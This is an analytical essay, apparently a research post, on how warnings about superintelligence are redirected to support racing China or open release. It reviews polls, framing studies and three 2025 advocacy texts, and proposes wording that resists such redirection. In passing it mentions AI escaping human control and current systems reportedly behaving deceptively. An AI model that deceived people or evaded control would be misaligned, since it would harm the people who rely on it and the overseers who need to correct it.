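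### How strong the "but China" reply is

America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, came closest to measuring how the argument about China leading in AI affects support for limits. In an undated poll, 66 per cent of Americans at first preferred policies that limit rapid AI development and 19 per cent preferred policies that allow it. After considering the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, 50 per cent preferred limits and 33 per cent wanted Americans to develop AI as quickly as possible. In the same poll, 74 per cent did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement limiting AI.

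A change of about 15 points is large for a poll, but the survey's design was weak. The same people answered twice, with no control group, so some may have changed their answers because they guessed from the questions what the pollster wanted to hear. The second question also referred to "Americans" developing AI, which makes speed sound more attractive. Even with these advantages, the reply did not produce a majority for rapid development.

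A more balanced survey asked about a treaty banning weapons that fire without a human decision, with inspections by a UN agency. The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gave 1,202 adults two arguments for the treaty and two against. The first argument for it, about the danger to civilians, convinced 81 per cent. A reply that countries and terrorists outside the treaty would gain an advantage convinced 60 per cent, so at least 41 per cent found both convincing. After all four arguments, 74 per cent favoured the treaty.

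This fits Chong and Druckman's finding that the stronger argument tends to win, but it doesn't show how many people the reply persuaded, because nobody stated a position before reading the arguments. The treaty supporters' argument also came last. The reply combined the point about rivals with claims that AI weapons would be more accurate and would protect soldiers. It didn't mention China, and a named rival might have been more persuasive.

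Polls that make people choose between stricter AI rules and staying ahead of China mostly find support for rules. In an April survey of 2,702 registered voters by Change Research, a majority preferred stricter rules even if America might lose its lead to China (Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). A year earlier, the firm had found majorities both for stricter rules at home and for keeping the American lead. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, March 2026) described a similar preference for rules, though a coalition of artists campaigning over AI had paid for that poll.

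Polls that don't make people choose between safety and leading in AI can make the public look much more enthusiastic about a race. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72 per cent of 2,000 Americans rated their country's leadership in AI at least 6 out of 10 in importance. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that only 43 per cent called it extremely or very important. The surveys used different scales, so the lower figure may not mean that opinion cooled. People can also want both leadership and rules, and neither result shows that they would give up safety for the lead.

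These polls mostly concern "stricter rules", which require less sacrifice than a pause. Someone might accept safety tests that delay American companies by a month but reject a treaty that delays them by two years. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, tested more specific proposals. In December 2025 they showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI, and randomly varied each proposal's aim, who would regulate, and whether the rules were national or international. This method, called a conjoint experiment, measures how much each feature affects people's choices.

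People chose proposals that put safety ahead of innovation 12 percentage points more often than proposals that put innovation first. This effect was about four times as large as either of the other two effects. Overall, people preferred international rules to national ones, but Americans had no clear preference either way, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. So support for international coordination is weaker in the two countries that would matter most to an agreement on superintelligence.

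Lundgren and Tallberg varied the policies but not the warnings. People who saw AI as riskier preferred safety more strongly, but this is a correlation, and general caution could explain both the perceived risk and the preference. There seems to be no comparable experiment on open release, so we don't know whether hearing that attackers already have strong models makes people more or less supportive of publishing weights.

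### Warning people in advance

Psychologists have tested whether warning people about a misleading argument beforehand helps them resist it. William McGuire called this inoculation in the 1960s because people see a weakened version of the argument and a rebuttal before they see the full one.

Sander van der Linden and colleagues tested about 2,000 Americans in a study published in 2017. Telling people that 97 per cent of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming raised their estimates of that agreement by about 20 points. Nearly all of that gain disappeared if people then read a misleading petition that denied the agreement. A short warning that some groups try to mislead the public preserved about a third of the gain, and a detailed rebuttal of the petition preserved about two thirds.

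Warning people in advance about the China argument might similarly preserve some of a risk claim's effect. But the petition misstated a fact that anyone could check, whereas "China will race whatever America does" is a forecast and may turn out to be correct. Someone giving an honest warning could explain that the forecast is a separate premise and describe the evidence on it, but could not call it a trick. Also, the climate experiment measured what people believed about scientists, and protecting a belief does not necessarily change which policy people support.

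### The public and officials

A frame that changes public opinion may still not change policy. Lundgren and Tallberg compared the major approaches to AI policy and judged the American one, which emphasizes innovation and industry-led rules, to be the least consistent with public preferences, including those of Americans. The "but China" reply seems to work much better in Washington than in polls. Samm Sacks told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Abiri reports that American officials use the same reply against a global pause, and cites scholars who think that fear of falling behind also shapes China's regulations.

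One explanation is that officials hold different views from the public. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, people with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs had a weaker preference for safety over innovation than others did. But these people were not officials, and they had a stronger preference for government regulation over company self-regulation. Another explanation is that officials hear more from companies, and that few voters choose a candidate because of AI.

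Experiments on officials are rare. In a field experiment published in 2023, Kaylyn Jackson Schiff and Daniel Schiff emailed more than 7,000 American state legislators about AI policy. Messages with either a story or expert information made legislators roughly 30 per cent more likely to engage with the material than a plain message did. Clicking on a link shows attention but doesn't show support for a treaty or a race to build AI, so the study can't show whether a frame changes how an official votes.

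### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to test redirection directly, by giving people the same warning and then appeals for opposite policies. Such an experiment could use ten groups. Five would first read a warning, for example that AI may soon escape human control, and five would read a neutral text of the same length. In each set of five, one group would read nothing more, and the other four would each read an appeal for a different policy: coordination, racing, open release or restriction. Everyone would then rate all four policies and choose one.

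The racing groups show how this would work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that support for racing is as follows.

| First text | No appeal | Appeal for racing |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 50% | 55% |
| Warning | 45% | 60% |

By itself, the warning lowers support for racing by 5 points. When an advocate of racing uses it, it raises support by 5 points, from 55 to 60 per cent. That would be redirection, and a survey that tested only the warning would not have shown it. If support were instead 50 per cent among people who heard the advocate use the warning, the warning would still have lowered support, and the advocate would have done better to leave it out.

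Researchers would need about 800 people in each group, or 8,000 in all, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the 10-point difference between those two effects. Hoes and Gilardi recruited more than that. Detecting a 5-point difference would take over 3,000 people per group, so a smaller experiment that found no difference would be weak evidence that none exists.

The survey should also ask about the bridging premises, such as whether China would keep an agreement or whether a leading country would use its lead for safety. If the racing appeal changed those beliefs but not concern about AI, researchers would know which part of the argument had worked. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, a pilot with 42 people, measured one such belief. After imagining a national conflict driven by AI, participants put the chance of a robust pause by the United States and China at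 19 per cent, up from 13. The sample was tiny, and people can think a pause is more likely without wanting one.

Researchers could add groups who see the author's own policy before the opposing appeal, or who are warned about that appeal in advance. They should also question everyone again some weeks later, since Chong and Druckman found that the order of messages matters more once time has passed. Legislative staff would be harder to recruit as a separate sample, but they advise the legislators who vote and have probably heard the "but China" reply many times.

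## Can advocates word risk claims so that they resist redirection?

Without an experiment on redirection, advocates have to rely on reasoning and past cases. They can't stop people from adding premises to a warning, but they can state their own premises where people usually add theirs. Anyone who wants a different policy then has to disagree openly with the text.

Six methods address the features that seem to make warnings easy to redirect:

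- *Name the remedy and the conditions for ending it.* Readers then know whether "urgent" means building faster or slower.
- *Say that the danger is the same whoever builds the system.* This makes it harder to blame only a rival, or to treat the dangerous technology as a prize.
- *State the bridging premises and the evidence that would change them.* Inevitability, for example, often enters an argument as a premise that nobody defends.
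- *Answer the strongest opposite use in the same text.* For superintelligence, this is usually the argument that America needs a long lead over China to have time for safety.
- *Ask for something checkable.* People can read their own policy into "priority" or "safety", but not so easily into a date or a number.
- *Disclose the speaker's interest.* Readers can then allow for it themselves, before a critic uses it to dismiss the warning.

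### Three texts from autumn 2025

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. MIRI's *Summary* of a treaty it drafted two months later states the book's main claim more exactly: if anyone, anywhere, builds superhuman AI with current methods, the most likely outcome is catastrophe. Someone who believes this has no reason to want America to build it before China, because an American system would kill Americans too.

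Yudkowsky also wanted a specific remedy, an effective international treaty shutting AI down. He told The New York Times that he would call the book a success if it helped bring one about, according to The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*. He called anything else "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death".

MIRI's draft treaty would be hard for an official to cite in support of an AI race, because it states its remedy in terms that can be checked. The United States and China would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. By 2025, about 30 models, starting with GPT-4, had been trained with more than ten times that amount. Owners of computing clusters larger than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, roughly $500,000 worth of hardware, would have to move them to monitored facilities. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve any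 training run above a hundredth of the limit.

The words "present methods" still allow the claim to be redirected. Aschenbrenner, who argued in *Situational Awareness* for a long American lead, could accept MIRI's claim and reply that the leading country should use its lead to find better methods. MIRI can't honestly drop the qualifier, because it wants the treaty to provide time for that research. MIRI and Aschenbrenner disagree about whether one country should do the research while racing or everyone should stop first.

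The word "anyone" also strengthens the case for sabotage. If a superintelligence built anywhere would kill everyone, every state has a reason to attack any project that comes close to building one. MIRI accepts this, and its draft would let states use narrow cyber or military attacks against such a project in an emergency or after other measures had failed. A reader looking to the book for an alternative to conflict might find this as alarming as a race.

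The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which two non-profits launched at the UN General Assembly the same month, asks for less. It calls on governments to agree by the end of 2026 on enforceable international limits on AI uses and behaviours that are too dangerous to permit. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed it, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton. The campaign lists signatories' employers, so readers can see that some signatories endorsed limits on their own companies' products.

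Anyone can check whether governments meet the deadline, and they will almost certainly miss it, since in late November Guterres was still asking them to agree on a framework within another year. The campaign deliberately endorses no specific limits, offering only examples and leaving the choice to scientists and diplomats, so nobody can check whether a company complies.

One example would prohibit the uncontrolled release of AI agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure, including by exploiting software flaws faster than defenders can fix them. Z.ai, which signed the call, published GLM-5.3 in August 2026, and Ament and colleagues later used the model to build working attacks on Firefox. People could argue about whether GLM-5.3 would cross such a line, but Z.ai broke no promise, because the call does not include that line.

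The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* followed on 22 October, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers will do it "safely and controllably" and until the public strongly supports it. More than 71,000 people have signed the statement.

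The 2023 extinction statement described a danger but no remedy. The institute put the dangers in an introductory paragraph and only the remedy, a prohibition, in its statement, so a politician who quotes the statement has to quote the prohibition. Coxon's first post, by contrast, let people share the warning without a remedy.

The statement doesn't address the argument about China. Tegmark, the institute's president, answered that argument in a debate with Dean Ball, which Shapira published with a transcript as *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. Tegmark distinguished a race for economic and military dominance, which a country can win with AI tools it controls, from a "suicide race" to release a superintelligence that nobody can control. He also argued that China's leaders would never let a company build something that might overthrow them.

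Tegmark's distinction is useful, but his evidence about China is weak. He said that Musk gave Chinese officials this warning in 2023, that they looked unhappy, and that China issued AI rules within a month. The timing doesn't show that the warning caused the rules. Also, most people who read the statement will not have heard the debate.

An answer about China also has to fit the policy it defends. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety measures would affect the race so little that even the direction of the effect is uncertain. This is a good reply to opponents of safety tests, but it doesn't help the institute much, because a prohibition on superintelligence would affect the race a great deal.

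### How opponents answered

Ball criticised the proposed remedy, a law against superintelligence. He told Tegmark that such a law would have to define superintelligence, and would probably also ban useful systems, such as one that had largely solved mathematics but posed no threat. He also thought researchers could not find out whether superintelligence was safe without building at least parts of it, so some authorised group would have to do that and would then have a monopoly on a very powerful technology.

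Tegmark replied that the law need not define superintelligence. It could instead require companies to convince independent experts that a powerful system was safe, as drug companies must before selling a medicine. Ball pointed out that this was a licensing system, not a ban. Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, also described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" in the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026). So even some of the statement's supporters read "prohibition" differently.

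The institute has also used different definitions of superintelligence. On its statement page, the term means systems that significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the wording in Hardin's release is "most". A system that was better than everyone at science and programming but poor at managing people might meet only the looser definition.

The bill Sanders introduced with Representative Greg Casar in September 2026 gives Ball's worry some support. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would ban both superintelligence and systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to deceive people. The red-lines campaign says some existing systems have already behaved deceptively, so the ban might cover models that people use now. The bill would also pause advanced AI development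 until a new federal department had written safety rules.

That goes further than some of the statement's signatories expected. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Mowshowitz wrote that the statement's strongest critics did not expect superintelligence within a few years. If they were right, he argued, a reasonable prohibition would barely affect AI development in the meantime.

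Other critics returned to the argument that the technology is inevitable, which the statement does not discuss. Within days, Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) called the statement a futile attempt to halt technological progress.

Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that America "totally" rejected centralised control and global governance of AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. Axios (2025) reported that no American official spoke at a New York event that month on possible red lines, though people from Chinese and Canadian AI safety institutes did. Kratsios repeated the position in New Delhi in February 2026 (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026).

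Critics mostly disputed whether the book's claim was true. Lawfare called the central thesis unproven because it depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI could really defeat humanity, and what happens before anyone builds a superhuman system. In *More Was Possible*, Collier complained that Yudkowsky and Soares did not fully explain some premises.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), whose critics say their work will destroy the world, welcomed having the book to answer. They wrote that people worried about AI had no standard argument, and that the book came closest to providing one. This is an advantage of making a definite claim, because opponents who attack it directly have less reason to use it to support another policy.

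| Text | Who signed or praised it | How opponents answered | Use for an opposite policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Praise from Bengio, Steve Bannon and Whoopi Goldberg | The claim is unproven | No prominent case |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | Over 300 prominent people and 90 organisations, including Z.ai | America rejects global governance | No prominent case, though Z.ai published GLM-5.3 |
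| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Over 71,000 people, including Bengio, Bannon and Prince Harry | A ban is vague, futile or likely to create a monopoly | No prominent case |

The praise for the book comes from a retrospective by Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*. They also report that Congressman Brad Sherman held up the book in Congress in January.

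The last column of the table is encouraging but weak evidence that the wording worked. Transformer's *Book Review* notes that Yudkowsky had earlier helped DeepMind find the investor whose money helped start the race he was warning about. By 2025 the large AI companies already existed, and supporters of racing had Aschenbrenner's version of the argument, which suited them much better than a book demanding a shutdown. They may have ignored Yudkowsky and Soares's book because they had no use for it. The day before Sanders and Casar published their bill, Trump treated superintelligence as a prize without citing either text, saying that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

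### One claim, rewritten three times

An advocate who wants an agreement with China might warn, "Superintelligent AI could be catastrophic, and America must act before it is too late." Supporters of all four policies could quote this loose warning, because "act" could mean negotiating, building first, publishing models or restricting them.

The first change is to specify whose AI would be dangerous: *Superintelligent AI built with today's methods could escape control and kill people everywhere, whichever country or company builds it.* This wording keeps people from using the warning against China alone. A supporter of racing can still argue that America should lead so that it has time to find better methods, and a supporter of open release can argue that outside researchers need the weights to find those methods.

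The second change adds a remedy that people can check: *The United States and China should agree not to train models above a fixed amount of computing power until scientists chosen by both countries confirm that developers can control them. Inspectors from both countries should monitor every large data centre.* Racing to build such a model now contradicts the text, and so does building one to publish it. Someone could still quote the warning to argue for publishing smaller models, but this would not conflict with the author's policy. The main way left to use the warning for the opposite policy is to argue that China would cheat, so America should not wait.

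The third change is to state the premise behind the agreement and answer that objection: *This plan works only if inspectors can detect a forbidden training run before it gives the cheater a decisive lead. If trials show that they can't, the two countries will need a different plan. A lead would make AI safer only if the leading country stopped development to work on safety.* Opponents who expect China to cheat would then have to explain why the inspectors would fail, and those who want a lead would have to say when the leader would stop.

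Someone who thinks a world under Chinese dominance would be worse than a large risk of catastrophe can accept every sentence and still want to race. That disagreement is about values, so evidence about inspectors won't settle it. The third change also gives opponents something new to quote, which an author has to accept when stating what evidence would change a policy. If the trials went badly, opponents could cite the author's own admission that the plan had failed.

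The final version is also several times longer than the original, so people will shorten it, and a headline might include only the first change. An author should therefore put the remedy in the sentence that others are most likely to repeat, as the Future of Life Institute did.

### What precise wording costs

Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed the 2023 statement, which proposed no remedy. None of them is among the prominent signatories Hardin lists for the 2025 prohibition. OpenAI's chief scientist signed the red-lines call, which names a remedy but leaves its content open. A more definite remedy may therefore lose the support of the people who run AI companies, although the enormous growth of their businesses since 2023 may also explain the difference. The prohibition still drew more signatures overall, with more than twice as many as the pause letter.

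Supporters of the prohibition fear different things. Tegmark told Ball that Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, saw loss of control as a threat to national security. Bannon worried that workers would come to depend on handouts, and religious leaders worried about human dignity. Signatories also disagree about the goal. In Hardin's release, Bengio spoke of advancing safely towards superintelligence, while the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore called it "completely unnecessary".

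A coalition whose members support the same policy for different reasons may divide when someone has to write the rules. Ball feared that a regulator including union representatives might block a useful model because it would replace workers, even if nobody on the panel thought the model could take over the world. A statement that names only a policy lets people use that policy against different dangers, while the 2023 statement let people who shared a fear support different policies.

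Conditions can also put off the people they were meant to win over. Mowshowitz quotes Ball as saying that he would have kept quiet if the statement had just said "we shouldn't do this ever". Ball objected to the safety condition because he didn't see how existing research could continue under it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, was surprised, because he had assumed the condition was a compromise for people like Ball. Mowshowitz doubted that Ball would have kept quiet, but an author still can't easily predict which phrase people will object to.

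When advocates pair a risk claim with an unpopular remedy, people may use the remedy to dismiss the danger. Mowshowitz regretted welcoming the 2023 pause letter. He wrote that opponents had since used it "as a club" against anyone who thought advanced AI might be dangerous, as though they had all wanted that pause. The letter's policy was hard to misstate, but people associated with the letter became easier to ridicule.

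Others can accept a warning about AI but reject the remedy attached to it. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach", Roll Call reports. Steinhauser had recently asked Trump and Xi for a verifiable deal.

A more serious drawback is that authors have a motive to exaggerate the risk. If superintelligence is almost certain to kill everyone, a lead is worthless and nobody should race, but some governments will accept a 10 per cent chance. In the earlier example of two states, racing was the better choice for each state when the risks were 10 and 30 per cent. An honest author who puts the chance at 10 per cent therefore can't make the case against racing by describing the danger alone, and also has to defend a premise about China or about values.

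In his debate with Tegmark, Ball put the chance that AI takes over and kills large numbers of people at about 0.01 per cent. Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90 per cent if nobody regulates AI. A reader unsure which figure to believe needs to know which policies still make sense if the risk is lower than the advocate thinks. For example, safety tests might still make sense, but MIRI's proposed ban on training anything near the size of GPT-4 might not.

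Authors can also be too certain about a remedy. A limit on computing power will stop working if researchers find ways to train dangerous models with less of it. MIRI's draft treaty would therefore let a technical body revise the limit, let the head of that body make emergency changes lasting up to 30 days, and restrict research into more efficient training. These provisions make the remedy less likely to fail, but governments would have to accept a more intrusive treaty before knowing whether it is necessary.

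Even a detailed plan can't stop a government from adopting only part of it. MIRI expects America and China to begin with modest steps, such as secure channels between senior officials and sharing information about powerful systems. In autumn 2026 the two governments set up a hotline and discussed similar exchanges while continuing to compete. They could treat these steps as the start of a ban or as a way to make accidents less likely while they race.

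### Keeping findings separate from policy

Some people who study AI risk would do better to leave policy recommendations out of their findings. An official who wants to know what a model can do may distrust a finding that comes with a draft treaty, because its author may have chosen the evidence to support the treaty. An expert on how models behave may also know little about arms control.

Bengio has kept his scientific reporting separate from his campaigning. He chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, which makes no specific recommendations, and he has separately signed both the red-lines call and the statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. A government that rejects the prohibition can still nominate experts to the report and use its findings. If Bengio had put the prohibition in the report, some of the more than 30 countries and international organisations involved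 would probably have left.

Findings without advice are easy to redirect, but researchers can make the redirection more obvious, without choosing a policy, by stating what would have to be true for each policy to work. Researchers who test a model's hacking skills could explain that publishing the weights would reduce attacks only if defenders gained more than attackers, and then say whether their experiments measured that. Ament and colleagues did something similar when they declined to judge how downloadable models would affect the balance between attackers and defenders. Someone who cites their experiment to support open release has to find evidence about that balance elsewhere.

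Careful wording may not prevent redirection, because authors cannot control what others add to their claims. Kratsios, for example, would almost certainly have rejected international red lines however their supporters had worded them.

But wording also affects people other than determined opponents. Specific wording helps undecided readers who see the original text tell what has changed, and it gives journalists and rival advocates something to ask about. If a senator cited MIRI's treaty as a reason for America to build superintelligence first, a reporter could read the treaty's limit on training aloud and ask which part the senator rejected. The word "priority" is too vague for that kind of question. Specific wording helps only if somebody checks the text, so it will help less with a post that millions of people see for a few seconds.

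### Clearer argument or manipulation

Choosing words for their effect can look like manipulation, and it is manipulation if it makes readers less able to judge the argument, for example by hiding a doubt or distorting a number. But a writer who names a remedy, states its premises and says what evidence would change them helps readers judge the argument by giving them more to disagree with. One test is whether the wording would still persuade readers who knew why the writer chose it. If the institute kept the dangers out of the statement so that people could not quote them alone, it could say so openly.

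Some of Tegmark's other choices do less well on this test. In Hardin's release he said that 95 per cent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll found that 5 per cent supported the current state of unregulated development, but the rest need not all oppose a race, since some may have been undecided or wanted only light rules. The release also reports that 64 per cent thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Tegmark didn't need the misleading figure, because this one is more relevant and still shows a clear majority.

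Tegmark also told Ball that the drug thalidomide had caused more than 100,000 American babies to be born without arms or legs. The usual estimate is about 10,000 affected children worldwide, very few of them American, because the Food and Drug Administration had refused to approve the drug. Tegmark probably misspoke, and the true history supports his case for approval before release much better than his version does.

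The red-lines campaign presents its precedents selectively. It cites the Biological Weapons Convention as proof that rivals can cooperate, without mentioning that the Soviet Union secretly violated it. It also cites the Trump administration's AI Action Plan as a sign that red lines are gaining momentum, because the plan calls for better ways to evaluate AI. But the plan is titled *Winning the Race*, so the campaign is using part of a document that promotes racing to support coordination. The campaign may be right that the same tests could support international limits, but it should say that the White House wanted them for a different purpose.

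Some advocates are vague on purpose, which is a harder case. Tegmark said the statement's lack of detail was "not a bug, but a feature". He compared it to laws against child pornography, where people first agreed they wanted a ban and experts then worked out the definitions. According to Mowshowitz, Scott Alexander also defended such statements as a way for people to learn how many others share a concern before anyone writes a plan.

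This is reasonable as long as nobody later claims that the signatories agreed to the plan. The institute can fairly cite its 71,000 signatures as opposition to building superintelligence now, but not as support for the pause on other advanced AI in Sanders and Casar's bill, because the statement did not include one.
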